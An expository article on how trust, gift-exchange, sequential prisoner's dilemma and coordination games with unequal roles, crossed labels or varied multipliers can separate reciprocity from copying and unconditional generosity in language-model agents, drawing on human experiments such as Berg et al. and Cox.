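# Games with unequal roles and payoffs as tests of whether language-model agents reciprocate

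## Games in which a favour cannot be returned by copying it

The trust game, also called the investment game, is an economics experiment in which one person can give money to a stranger, who can give some of it back. In a typical round, a sender and a receiver start with $10 each. The sender gives $5, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver, who now has $25, sends back $7. The sender finishes with $12 and the receiver with $18, so both are better off. The two are anonymous to each other and play only once, so the receiver could have kept all $25.

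When a receiver who has $25 returns $7 to a sender who has $5, the receiver may want to repay the sender, or may share with anyone who has less. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) may also have simply responded to one number with a similar number, a possibility few people would raise about a human player. Researchers now test language models with games they used to run on students, but the amount returned does not by itself show which explanation is correct. Games with unequal roles can help, because returning a favour in them often requires a different action from the partner's.

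### Repaying, copying and giving anyway

Reciprocity means returning a helpful act because the partner was helpful, at some cost to oneself. Economists call this positive reciprocity to distinguish it from revenge. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, describes it as conditional kindness, which a player would not have shown if the partner had not been kind. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, exclude kindness whose cost a player expects to recover in later rounds, since a purely selfish player has reason to show that kindness too.

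Copying means repeating the partner's last action, label or number regardless of its effect on anyone's payoff. Unconditional generosity means giving whether or not the partner was kind first, for instance out of altruism or a dislike of inequality.

An agent can have any one of these traits without the other two. Suppose three receivers each get $5 from a sender, which is tripled to $15. The first returns $7 out of reciprocity, and would have returned nothing if a lottery had moved the same money. The second returns $7 out of generosity, and would have returned the same amount after a lottery. The third returns $5 because the sender chose the number 5, and would return it even if each returned dollar became a fine on the sender. Real players may well combine these traits.

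The ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, cannot be used to distinguish an agent that returns favours from one that copies the label of its partner's last action. Cooperating helps the partner whichever player does it, so tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then doing whatever the partner did last, fits both behaviours.

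### Four games and what is unequal in them

In the trust game, the players have different actions to choose from. The sender sends *s* dollars, a whole number from 0 to 10. The receiver gets three times that amount and returns *r* dollars, anywhere from 0 to 3*s*. The sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r* dollars and the receiver with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. Returning the same sum does not return an equal favour, because sending $5 costs the sender $5 and brings the receiver $15, while returning $5 costs the receiver $5 and brings the sender only $5.

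In the gift-exchange game, a firm offers a wage and a worker responds with effort, so the worker cannot return a generous wage by sending one back. *Reputation or Reciprocity?* (Gächter and Falk, 2001) reports a version run in Vienna, in which the firm offers between 20 and 120 units of experimental money. The worker can refuse, which leaves both with nothing, or accept and choose an effort level between 0.1 and 1.0. Effort costs the worker nothing at 0.1, 6 units at 0.5 and 18 at 1.0. The firm earns (120 − wage) × effort, and the worker earns the wage minus the cost of effort minus a fixed 20. If the firm offers 60, a worker who chooses 0.1 earns 40 and leaves the firm with 6, while a worker who chooses 0.5 earns 34 and leaves the firm with 30. The worker can therefore give up 6 units to bring the firm another 24.

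In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same two actions, and only the order of play is unequal. The second mover sees the first mover's choice before choosing. For example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. After a cooperative first move, the second mover gets 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating, so returning the favour means giving up 2.

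When both players move at once, a player may defect only because they fear the partner is about to defect. *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* points out that a fixed order removes this uncertainty for the second mover within the round. In that experiment, which used a repeated version of the game, moving in sequence raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, but made little difference when they were very low or very high. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than anything else they varied, and that players reciprocated less when it cost them more. This is good evidence against unconditional altruism as the main motive. It is weaker evidence against copying, because "cooperate" is the helpful action in both roles, so a second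 mover who merely copied the first would look like a reciprocator.

In Battle of the Sexes, both players have the same two options and neither moves first. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tell the usual story in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but she would rather watch football and he would rather see the ballet. Suppose that an evening together pays 3 to the one whose favourite it is and 2 to the other, and that an evening apart pays nothing. Picking ballet is then a concession only for her. If she picks it on Monday, he returns the favour on Tuesday by picking football rather than copying her choice. People who play the game repeatedly tend to settle into alternating like this.

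A game can have more than one of these inequalities. In the trust game and gift exchange, the players have different action sets and also move in a fixed order, so the receiver and the worker see the other player's move before they respond, as the second mover does in the sequential dilemma.

### What purely selfish players would do

Economists derive the selfish prediction for the trust game by reasoning backwards from the last move. They assume that the game is played once, that each player cares only about their own money, and that each knows this about the other. The receiver moves last, holding 10 + 3*s* dollars. Returning any of it would leave the receiver with less and bring no later benefit, so the receiver returns nothing, whatever the sender did.

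The sender can work this out in advance. With *r* = 0, the sender's payoff is 10 − *s*, which is largest when *s* is zero. The sender therefore sends nothing, and the two players leave with a total of $20 instead of the $40 they would have had if the sender had sent everything.

The same reasoning applies to gift exchange and the sequential dilemma. A selfish worker chooses effort 0.1 at any acceptable wage. The firm therefore offers 21, the lowest whole number that leaves the worker better off than refusing, and earns 9.9 while the worker earns 1. (In Gächter and Falk's one-shot sessions, firms earned 19.4 on average and workers 35.3.) In the sequential dilemma, the second mover defects after either first move, so the first mover defects as well. In Battle of the Sexes, however, selfishness does not determine a single outcome. Both players going to the ballet and both going to the football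 are stable outcomes, since neither player gains by switching alone.

Cox points out that the prediction depends on both a theory of how players reason and an assumption that they care only about their own money. When the prediction fails, players who send or return something may be reasoning well but care about other things.

### The 1995 experiment

The prediction failed. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed the trust game to rule out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons for sending money. Each pair played once, and neither the other players nor the experimenters could link a decision to a person. On average, senders sent $5.16 of their $10 and receivers returned $4.66.

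EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary on a teaching website, shows that individual choices varied widely around the averages. All the participants were University of Minnesota undergraduates. Of the 32 senders, 30 sent something and five sent the full $10. Among the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, much as the selfish prediction says they should, and another twelve returned more than the sender had sent.

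The senders in 1995 lost 50 cents on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) quotes a survey of the field saying that a return of around zero on trust "seems fairly robust", and remarks that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. The receivers in 1995 gave back about 30 percent of the tripled money, a little below the mean of 37 percent in a later meta-analysis of human trust games, which *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses as its human benchmark.

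Receivers returned more dollars to kinder senders, with an average of $7.17 going to those who sent $5 and $10.20 to those who sent $10. However, the larger return was a smaller share of what the receiver had got from the transfer, 34 percent compared with 48 percent. Only six people sent $5 and five sent $10, so this is weak evidence, but it does not clearly show that larger favours earn proportionally larger returns.

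Berg and colleagues then ran a second treatment, called social history, in which 28 new pairs read a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done before making their own choices. The summary could have pushed those choices either way, because it showed that many receivers had kept everything but also that sending $5 or $10 had paid off on average. Senders sent an average of $5.36 and receivers returned an average of $6.46, which turned the first treatment's average loss into a gain of $1.10.

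The increase in sending was not statistically significant, and the increase in returns was significant only at the 10 percent level. The clearer change was that the amounts returned now followed the amounts sent more closely. Senders of $10 got back $13.17, up from $10.20, while senders of $5 still got back $7.14.

Some receivers may have just followed their predecessors' example, but players who matched the earlier average would have returned about $10 on a transfer of $10, not $13. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies*, later repeated the treatment and extended it to a chain of five sessions. Players in each session after the first read a report on the previous one. In the 1995 data, they found that the report had made players' choices bunch together more tightly. The bunching was weaker and mixed in their own data, so the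 effect of the history looks less secure than the basic result that people send and return money.

That basic result has held up better. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History: A Re-examination*, tested whether senders would send less if they were made to consider the receiver's incentives. They gave participants a questionnaire meant to prompt strategic reasoning and changed how the earlier results were presented, in some cases adding graphs to the tables. To their surprise, none of the treatments reduced the amount invested, and they could not replicate earlier reports of a reduction.

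Ortmann and colleagues tested the sender, but reciprocity in this game mostly concerns the receiver. Fehr and Gächter reviewed the 1995 experiment alongside several other one-shot studies and reported that 40 to 66 percent of people make reciprocal choices, while 20 to 30 percent behave quite selfishly. Cox objects that returning money does not show whether the receiver is repaying a kindness or would have given the money anyway, and that distinguishing the two requires a control in which the receiver faces the same division of money but no sender chose it.

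### When the player is a language model

A language-model agent plays by reading and writing text. In the procedure used by Akata and colleagues, a program gives the model a prompt that explains the payoffs in a few plain sentences, lists the history of the game so far, and asks which option the player chooses. The model answers with a single token, roughly a word or a letter. The program does the same for the other player, calculates the scores, and adds the round to both histories. It repeats this process for ten rounds. The options have the neutral names F and J so that a familiar word like "cooperate" cannot influence the answer.

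In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play the trust game. The models started with $10, chose how much to send, and were told that the experimenter would triple the amount sent. To imitate a pool of human subjects, the researchers had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and had each model play as all of them.

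No one is paid in these experiments, so "at some cost to oneself" in the definition of reciprocity now refers only to a score. A student in Minnesota who returned $7 went home with $7 less, whereas a model that returns $7 loses no money. Researchers can still test whether a model gives up points that the rules assign to it, and whether it gives up more after a kind act than after an unkind one. But a generous return is not evidence of a sacrifice in the sense that it was for Berg and colleagues.

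The samples also differ in kind, because the 32 senders are people and the 53 personas are prompts to one model. How much the model's answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating an identical prompt a hundred times adds little information. Xie and colleagues set it to 1 to get more varied decisions. The spread of answers does not correspond to the range of characters in a population in either case, and a narrow error bar mainly shows that the model responds consistently to that wording.

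The results also depend on whether the player has understood the game. Gächter and Falk did not start their sessions until every subject had answered a set of control questions correctly. Xie and colleagues checked how often a model's answers stayed within the $10 available, and most models did well. This is a much weaker test, because a model can respect the limit without having worked out who gains from the transfer. A model that has not worked this out might fall back on copying.

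The researcher also decides what the model remembers, because in these set-ups it recalls only the past rounds included in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how many are included, from 2 to 80. Separate questions need not share any memory. *Social Priors* (2026), for example, asks a model how much it would send and then, in a separate call, how much it would expect back after sending the full $10. The partner's last move appears in the prompt as a word or number that the model could simply repeat.

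Playing many rounds with one partner gives players a selfish reason to return favours, which the one-shot design of 1995 excluded. Gächter and Falk compared workers who met a new firm in each of ten periods with workers who stayed with one firm throughout. Effort rose with the wage in both groups, but the estimated slope was about 60 percent steeper in the lasting pairs, partly because some selfish workers imitated reciprocity while they could still gain from it. A model that repays favours in round three of ten could also be imitating reciprocity for later gain.

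A large advantage of using models as subjects is that a researcher can put the same model back in the same position, change only what the partner did, and compare the two answers. A person who has played the trust game once cannot play it again as if for the first time, so Cox let nobody take part in more than one session and had to compare different groups of people.

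## The view that unequal roles separate reciprocity from copying

An agent's response gap is how often it helps after the partner helped, minus how often it helps after the partner did not. An agent that repays every favour and otherwise never helps has a gap of +1. An agent that ignores its partner has a gap of 0, whether it helps every time or never.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured how often models cooperated after their partner cooperated and after it defected, in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. For Claude Opus 4.6 the rates were 92.8 and 4.5 percent, a gap of 0.88. For GPT-4.1 they were 72.2 and 1.5 percent, a gap of 0.71. Affonso classifies both models as strict reciprocators. He labelled the options with letters drawn afresh in each trial, so a habit of answering J cannot explain the result.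 But within a trial the same letter meant cooperation for both players, so a model that simply repeated its partner's last letter would have a gap of +1 and be classified the same way. A gap of 0.71 could therefore reflect reciprocity, copying or any mixture of them.

The argument for unequal roles is that they can distinguish reciprocity from copying. In the best designs, a copier and a reciprocator do opposite things. Biologists who study animals also have to distinguish the two. *Reciprocity*, a review of the animal evidence, describes experiments in which one rat moves a platform to bring food to another and the two swap roles up to six days later, with controls to rule out copying. *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats* notes that rats also trade different commodities, and in those trades the favour returned is a different act from the favour received.

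Except where a named study supplies them, the predictions below are original derivations from the rules of the games.

### Crossing the labels in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the options in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier are called J and F. With ordinary labels, both players help by choosing J, while with crossed labels, player A helps by choosing J and player B helps by choosing F. Crossing the labels swaps only the names of B's options, so the incentives stay the same.

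| A chooses | B chooses | Payoffs to A and B, ordinary labels | Payoffs to A and B, crossed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | J | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| J | F | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| F | J | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| F | F | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Suppose the agent under test plays B, and A has just helped it by choosing J. A copier also chooses J, which helps A when the labels are ordinary but leaves A with nothing when they are crossed. If A unkindly chooses F, the copier also chooses F, which helps A when the labels are crossed. With crossed labels, the copier therefore helps after every unkind act and never after a kind one, so its gap falls from +1 to −1. A reciprocator uses the payoffs to work out which option helps A. With crossed labels, it answers J with F and F with J, so its gap stays at +1.

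Most agents will probably do some of both repaying and copying. Let R be the part of the gap that comes from repaying and C the part that comes from copying. If the two parts add, the gap is R + C with ordinary labels and R − C with crossed labels. R is then half the sum of the two gaps, and C is half their difference.

Suppose a model has a gap of 0.70 with ordinary labels, about what Affonso found for GPT-4.1, and a gap of 0.10 with crossed labels, a number invented for this example. The estimate of reciprocity is (0.70 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.40, and the estimate of copying is (0.70 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.30.

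These figures would fit a model that reciprocates in 40 percent of rounds, copies in 30 percent, and ignores its partner in the other 30 percent, helping half the time. With ordinary labels, such a model helps in 85 percent of rounds after a kind act and 15 percent after an unkind one. With crossed labels, the rates are 55 and 45 percent. The same figures would also fit a model that always reciprocates on 40 percent of the prompts and always copies on 30 percent, so the estimate is an average and may not describe any single run.

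### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that R and C are the same in both versions, but crossing the labels could change them. Crossed payoffs are harder to follow, and a model that loses track of them may copy instead. If R is 0.60 and C is 0.10 with ordinary labels, but R drops to 0.30 and C rises to 0.20 with crossed ones, the gaps are again 0.70 and 0.10, and the formula returns 0.40 for R and 0.30 for C. These estimates understate reciprocity in the ordinary game by a third and overstate copying in both games.

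A third version of the game would help to check this. A would choose between J and F, and B between Q and X, with the order of the options shuffled separately for each player. B would then have no letter to copy, so the gap should equal R. If the tendencies add, this gap should be halfway between the other two, at 0.40 in the example. A gap of 0.60 would suggest that crossing the labels had disturbed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

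The estimate also assumes that the model interprets the payoffs correctly. A model that tries to repay A but treats J as the friendly option for everyone would answer J with J, and its gap would be −1, the same as a copier's. A negative gap with crossed labels is therefore evidence of copying only if the model, when asked separately, correctly identifies what each player earns in all four cases and which of its own options gives the partner more.

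Testing whether models understand a game requires asking them about it, because the scores alone don't show this. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, confirmed from their game logs that a player's score rose strongly with the partner's cooperation (a rank correlation of 0.92) and barely depended on the player's own. They note that this validates the payoffs and the meaning of the two actions but doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma.

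*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a design similar to the crossed-label one. It runs each game with new labels and a new story but the same payoffs, and also with altered payoffs that no longer reward the behaviour familiar from human studies. In the altered naming game, for instance, players score by choosing different names instead of the same one. This is a good way to detect whether a model is reproducing memorised material about a famous game. It does not isolate copying of the partner, because that requires the same label to have opposite effects in the two roles.

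Crossing the labels does not distinguish reciprocity from a tendency to repeat one's own moves. Han and colleagues found that a model's own last move generally influenced its next move more than the partner's last move did. If agents repeat their opening move forever and their partners repay whatever they get, the agents that open by helping receive help in nearly every round, and those that open by harming receive harm. Pooled together, these agents show a gap close to +1 with either set of labels, although none of them responds to its partner.

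Random moves by a scripted partner would remove this link. They would also deal with an agent that plays win-stay, lose-shift, repeating its move after a good payoff and switching after a bad one, because its gap averages 0 against a random partner. In a pair that mostly cooperates, this rule can produce a large positive gap. For example, if the agent helped in 80 percent of the previous rounds, regardless of what the partner did, the gap is 0.60. The drawback of random moves is that a model may detect that they follow no pattern and stop reciprocating because doing so gains it nothing.

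A single round played in sequence avoids all of this. The researcher shows the agent A's choice and asks for B's, so B has no earlier move of its own to repeat and no later round to gain from. A purely selfish B harms A in either case, so its gap is 0, and a copier still has a gap of −1 when the labels are crossed. This seems the cleanest form of the test, but it doesn't rule out one kind of generosity. A B that merely dislikes unequal payoffs would choose 3 each after a kind act and 1 each after an unkind one, which gives the same gap of +1 as a reciprocator.

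### Changing the multiplier in the trust game

The sender and the receiver in a trust game share no action labels, but both choose dollar amounts. The receiver can therefore still copy the sender by returning the number it was sent.

Reciprocity on its own does not fix an amount. One natural benchmark is the return that leaves both players with the same money. If the experimenter multiplies the transfer *s* by *m* instead of 3 and the receiver returns *r*, the sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r* dollars and the receiver with 10 + *ms* − *r*. Setting these equal gives 2*r* = *ms* + *s*, so

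*r* = (*m* + 1)*s* / 2.

For a transfer of $5, the equal split is a return of $7.50 if the experimenter doubles the money, $10 if the experimenter triples it and $15 if the multiplier is 5. The copier returns $5 each time. (A transfer of $4 or $6 avoids the half dollar, which matters if the rules allow only whole dollars.)

Most trust games use only a multiplier of 3, which cannot distinguish a receiver who copies the sender's number from one who returns a third of the money received. On a $5 transfer, a receiver who returns a third sends back $3.33, $5 and $8.33 at multipliers of 2, 3 and 5, so the amount matches the sender's number only when the multiplier is 3. Varying the transfer at that multiplier does not help, because both receivers return $2 on $2 and $9 on $9. The human average of 37 percent comes to $5.55 out of $15, so a model that copied the number 5 would come close to the human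 average.

The difference can also disappear because of the starting money. If the receiver starts with nothing instead of $10 and the sender's $5 is tripled, returning $5 leaves each player with $10. Copying, sharing a third and splitting equally then all lead to the same return.

Returning $5 at every multiplier still does not prove copying. A receiver may reason that the sender gave up $5 and should not lose by it, which is a sensible way to repay someone. Changing the units can distinguish copying from this kind of repayment. Suppose the receiver returns tokens worth 50 cents each, and the multiplier is 5. Copying the number means returning 5 tokens. Making up the sender's loss takes 10, returning a third of the money takes about 17, and an equal split takes 30.

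A return that rises with the multiplier does not prove reciprocity either, because the larger numbers in the prompt could by themselves change what the model returns. Han and colleagues multiplied every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma by the same constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. This did not change the strategic problem, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. Researchers who vary the multiplier should also run a version of the game with the amounts stated in cents, to measure the effect of larger numbers alone.

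In gift exchange, effort and wages run on different scales, but a worker could still copy the wage's relative position. In Gächter and Falk's version, an offer of 60 is 40 percent of the way up the wage range, so a copier would choose an effort of 0.46, which is 40 percent of the way up the effort range. A worker who wanted to repay the firm might well choose a similar effort. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can reverse the effort scale, so that the worker chooses an amount of slacking and a higher number means less work. A better wage should then lead a copier to pick a higher number and a reciprocator to pick a lower one.

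### When copying prevents turn-taking and when it produces it

In Battle of the Sexes, the same choice already means different things for the two players. He prefers ballet and she prefers football, so picking ballet is a concession only for her. Suppose both go to the ballet on Monday. If both are copiers, each repeats the other's last choice, so they go to the ballet every night and he always gets his favourite. If both are reciprocators, he returns her concession on Tuesday by picking football, and she also picks football because he did not concede on Monday. They then alternate for the rest of the game.

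This comparison works only if the players choose the same venue on the first evening. Two copiers who start at different venues swap places every night and never meet. Two strict reciprocators who start apart never meet either, since both keep insisting or both keep conceding.

A scripted partner avoids this difficulty. Akata and colleagues included one that alternates between the two options, starting with the other player's favourite. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 used earlier, an agent that opens with its favourite and then returns each concession earns 25 points over ten rounds. A copier that opens the same way earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its choices are always one round behind its partner's. An agent that picks its own favourite every time, as GPT-4 tended to do, earns 15.

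The score of 25 is strong evidence against copying but weaker evidence for reciprocity. A selfish agent that has spotted the pattern will also go wherever its partner is about to go, since conceding earns it 2 points in that round and refusing earns it none.

Battle of the Exes looks similar but fails as a test of copying. *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) introduced it with a story about two former partners who take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets a higher payoff than the other. If they go to the same shop, both get nothing. In the experiment, the worse option paid 1 cent, and the better one paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 4 cents in the high-stakes version.

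In a single round, the efficient outcome is always unfair to one player. Over many rounds, the players can be both fair and efficient by taking turns at the better shop, but they can end up doing this by copying each other as well as by exchanging favours. Suppose A goes to the better shop on the first day and B to the worse one. If each copies the other's last choice, they swap shops every day. Two reciprocators do the same. Going to the worse shop is a concession whichever player does it, so returning the partner's favour means repeating the partner's act.

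The copiers would even outperform people. Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 284 pairs of players online. In the version where both players had to commit to a choice before moving, pairs earned about 70 percent of what they could have earned. On a fairness scale where 1 means that both players got the better payoff equally often, they averaged 0.62 with low stakes and 0.51 with high stakes. Two copiers who start at different shops get full marks for both efficiency and fairness. (Two who start at the same shop stay there together and earn nothing.)

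An agent can also do well without copying anyone. *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated players for the game that combine simple reflexes, such as steering away from the other player, with learning from reward. The only input to the learning part is whether the player's last round ended in the high payoff, the low payoff or a tie. These players matched human pairs in efficiency and fairness, although nothing in their design represents a debt to the partner.

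Better measures of turn-taking do not separate reciprocity from copying. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a related game in which several players compete for one reward. They show that payoffs can be shared quite evenly even when the players take turns less well than random players would, so they propose measures based on the order of outcomes. These measures detect alternation better, but two copiers in Battle of the Exes alternate perfectly.

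The difference comes from the labels. If each player's options are called "insist" and "concede", Battle of the Exes and Battle of the Sexes have the same structure. Both players get nothing if they both insist or both concede, and otherwise the one who insists gets more. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) likewise treats the version of Battle of the Exes with simultaneous choices as equivalent to Battle of the Sexes. An experimenter can therefore fix the game by calling the better shop J for one player and F for the other. The players then have to choose the same letter to avoid each other, and once they do, copying again keeps them repeating the same outcome.

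### Copying the effect of an act

A more capable copier could pass most of these tests. It could work out how the partner's act changed its own payoff and then change the partner's payoff in the same way, instead of repeating the act. With crossed labels, it would answer J with F, as a reciprocator does.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) at the AI company DeepMind built very similar agents. These were reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward, rather than language models. One type, the innovator, learns only from its own reward. The other, the imitator, also receives a penalty that grows with the difference between its own "niceness" and the innovator's.

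Niceness is an estimate of how much an act changes the other player's expected future reward. Let V be the imitator's expected future reward given the innovator's current situation, and let Q be the same expectation once the innovator has chosen a particular action. The niceness of that action is Q − V. The program adds up the niceness of a player's recent acts, giving older ones less weight, to get a total N. The extra reward for the imitator is −(N of the imitator − N of the innovator)², so the imitator loses reward by being either less nice or nicer than the innovator.

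Eccles and colleagues tried this in Coins, a game on a small grid where coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. As with crossed labels, the same action can have different effects depending on who takes it. If the red player takes a red coin, the blue player loses nothing, but if the blue player copies this by taking a red coin, the red player loses 2 points. The trained niceness estimate reflected this difference, averaging −0.35 for picking up the other player's coin and almost exactly 0 for picking up one's own. Pairs with an imitator earned more in total than pairs of selfish learners, although an earlier method that switches between ready-made cooperative and selfish strategies did better still.

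In Cleanup, a larger game in which players have to clear a shared river before apples will grow, the researchers also tested agents that had learned only to imitate the innovator's behaviour, with no reward for matching its niceness. Groups with these imitators did no better than purely selfish ones. This is some evidence that matching the effects of another player's actions can sustain cooperation when copying the actions themselves cannot. However, the imitators learned the innovator's general habits slowly, over many games, and did not respond to its last move within a game, so the result is little evidence about a copier that plays tit-for-tat.

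Eccles and colleagues describe their method as "not applicable in asymmetric games", which limits its use here. The program learns how the innovator's acts affect the imitator, then uses the same estimate to evaluate the imitator's own acts. This only works if both players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. In Coins, the researchers had to swap the colours in the innovator's observations by hand so that "my coin" looked the same to both players. In a crossed-label game, the agent has to do this relabelling itself.

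Whether niceness matching counts as copying depends on how copying is defined. It is not copying in the sense used so far, because an agent that matches niceness responds to payoffs and may choose a different act to produce a similar effect. It also gives up a point in the game when it leaves the other player's coin alone. But it ignores why the partner helped and what the partner gave up to do so. If an experimenter forced a sender to transfer $5, an agent that matched only effects would respond exactly as it would to a voluntary gift, though many people would say that the recipient of a forced transfer owes nothing.

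Niceness in this sense also differs from the usual meaning of kindness. It compares an act with what the player was expected to do, so a player who always helps scores near 0 and gets no credit for being reliable.

It seems fair to call effect-matching a minimal form of reciprocity because, unlike an agent that copies labels, an effect-matching agent uses the consequences of its partner's act to decide how to treat the partner. In a richer form, the agent would also respond to the partner's intentions, but crossing the labels cannot show whether it does.

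The trust game can separate literal effect-matching from an equal split. Suppose both players start with $10 and the sender transfers $5, which the experimenter triples, making the receiver $15 better off. To match that effect, the receiver has to send back all $15, which leaves the sender with $20 and the receiver with $10. At multipliers of 2 and 5, the matching returns are $10 and $25. Matching requires returning the full multiplied amount because only the sender's transfer is multiplied, and few people would regard that as the obvious way to thank the sender.

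### Predictions for each game

The trust game entries assume a reciprocator that aims for an equal split, and the turn-taking game entries assume that both players follow the same rule after a successful first round.

| Game | Copies the act or number | Matches the effect | Reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary labels | Gap of +1 | Gap of +1 | Gap of +1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, crossed labels | Gap of −1 | Gap of +1 | Gap of +1 |
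| Trust game, $5 sent, multiplier 2 | Returns $5 | Returns $10 | Returns $7.50 |
| Trust game, $5 sent, multiplier 3 | Returns $5, also a third of the money received | Returns $15 | Returns $10 |
| Trust game, $5 sent, multiplier 5 | Returns $5 | Returns $25 | Returns $15 |
| Gift exchange, worker chooses effort | Higher number for a higher wage | Higher number for a higher wage | Higher number for a higher wage |
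| Gift exchange, worker chooses slacking | Higher number for a higher wage | Lower number for a higher wage | Lower number for a higher wage |
| Battle of the Sexes | Same venue every time | Alternates | Alternates |
| Battle of the Exes | Alternates | Alternates | Alternates |

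## The view that returned money is mostly unconditional generosity

Crossed labels and unusual multipliers can rule out copying, but a receiver who merely dislikes inequality may still return exactly what a reciprocator would. Cox objected for this reason to Fehr and Gächter's survey, which had counted the money people return in trust and gift-exchange games as documented reciprocity.

### Why a rising return is not proof

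Receivers return more to senders who sent more, but they could do this without responding to the kindness. Suppose a receiver wants to end up with 60 percent of the pair's total money. If the sender sends $2, the pair has $24. The receiver holds $16 of it, keeps $14.40 and returns $1.60. If the sender sends $5, the pair has $30, and the receiver keeps $18 and returns $7. If the sender sends all $10, the pair has $40, and the receiver keeps $24 and returns $16.

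These returns are 27, 47 and 53 percent of the tripled money, so both the amount and the share rise with the size of the favour. Yet this receiver feels no gratitude and would give the same amounts if a lottery had transferred the money. A receiver who wants an equal split returns $4, $10 and $20, an even steeper rise.

In the trust game, a larger transfer is a kinder act, but it also leaves the receiver richer and the sender poorer. Because these always occur together, a researcher cannot determine from the game alone whether the receiver is responding to the kindness or to the change in how much money each player has.

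### The three treatments

Cox's solution was to run the trust game alongside two other games that each remove one player's decision. He ran all three with students at the University of Arizona in November 2000.

Treatment A was the trust game itself, with 32 pairs and the usual $10 for each player.

In treatment B, with 30 pairs, senders made the same choice and the experimenter again tripled the money, but receivers could not return anything. If senders give more in A than in B, the extra measures trust, because only senders in A could hope to get money back.

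Treatment C was the receiver control, in which the senders made no decision. Cox took the 32 divisions of money that senders had created in treatment A and gave them to 32 new pairs as starting amounts. If a sender in A had sent $5, for instance, a pair in C started with $5 for the sender and $25 for the receiver. The receiver could then give the sender anything from nothing to $15, the same choice that the receiver in A had.

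Cox did not tell the participants in C where their starting amounts came from. If they had known that an earlier sender's choice had increased those amounts, some might have given their own partner more in response to that stranger's kindness, and the control would no longer have measured unconditional generosity.

Let *r*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) be the amount that a receiver returns in the trust game after a transfer of *s*, and *r*<sub>C</sub>(*s*) the amount the receiver gives in the control when starting from the same division. The receiver shows positive reciprocity if

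*r*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) > *r*<sub>C</sub>(*s*).

The receiver gives more to a person who chose to send the money than to a person who is equally poor through nobody's choice.

The reasoning behind the criterion also shows where the cost of reciprocity comes in. Let *u* be the receiver's satisfaction with a division, where the receiver's own money comes first and the sender's second. In the control, the receiver picks the division they like best, so for every permitted *r*,

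*u*(10 + 3*s* − *r*<sub>C</sub>, 10 − *s* + *r*<sub>C</sub>) ≥ *u*(10 + 3*s* − *r*, 10 − *s* + *r*).

The trust game offers the receiver the same divisions. Someone who cares only about who ends up with what will therefore choose the same one again, however altruistic they are. Someone who returns more than this has accepted a division that they would have liked less if the sender had not been kind. (Since players deal in whole dollars, Cox's strict version for a single person requires a difference of more than a dollar. He drops this margin when he compares averages.)

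This comparison assumes that people have the same preferences in both games. One of the paper's referees argued that the two games might bring to mind different norms of fairness or rules of thumb. A receiver in the trust game is giving something back, while a receiver in the control is giving money to a stranger unprompted, and people may well have separate habits for the two situations. Cox left this question to later researchers. If the referee is right, a gap between the games could reflect a habit of returning things as well as a wish to repay a particular kindness.

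### How much of the return was reciprocity

Senders sent an average of $5.97 in the trust game and $3.63 when they could get nothing back. Receivers returned an average of $4.94 in the trust game and $2.06 in the control.

On these averages, receivers would have given 42 percent of what they returned anyway, and reciprocity accounts for the other 58 percent. "Mostly unconditional" better describes the senders, who gave 61 percent as much when they could get nothing back. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* cites Cox as finding that reciprocity explains only a relatively small fraction of the returned money, which is hard to reconcile with 58 percent. The claim would make more sense as a share of all the money that receivers got from the transfer, since the $2.88 difference is 16 percent of an average of $17.91.

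Both percentages are very imprecise. The standard deviations Cox reports imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $0.20 to $5.60 for the difference. At the lower end, nearly all of the average return is generosity, and at the upper end none of it is.

Cox tested the difference with a one-tailed t-test (*p* = 0.018), a one-tailed Mann-Whitney test (*p* = 0.061), and an Epps-Singleton test (*p* = 0.219). For the senders, all three tests gave *p* = 0.010.

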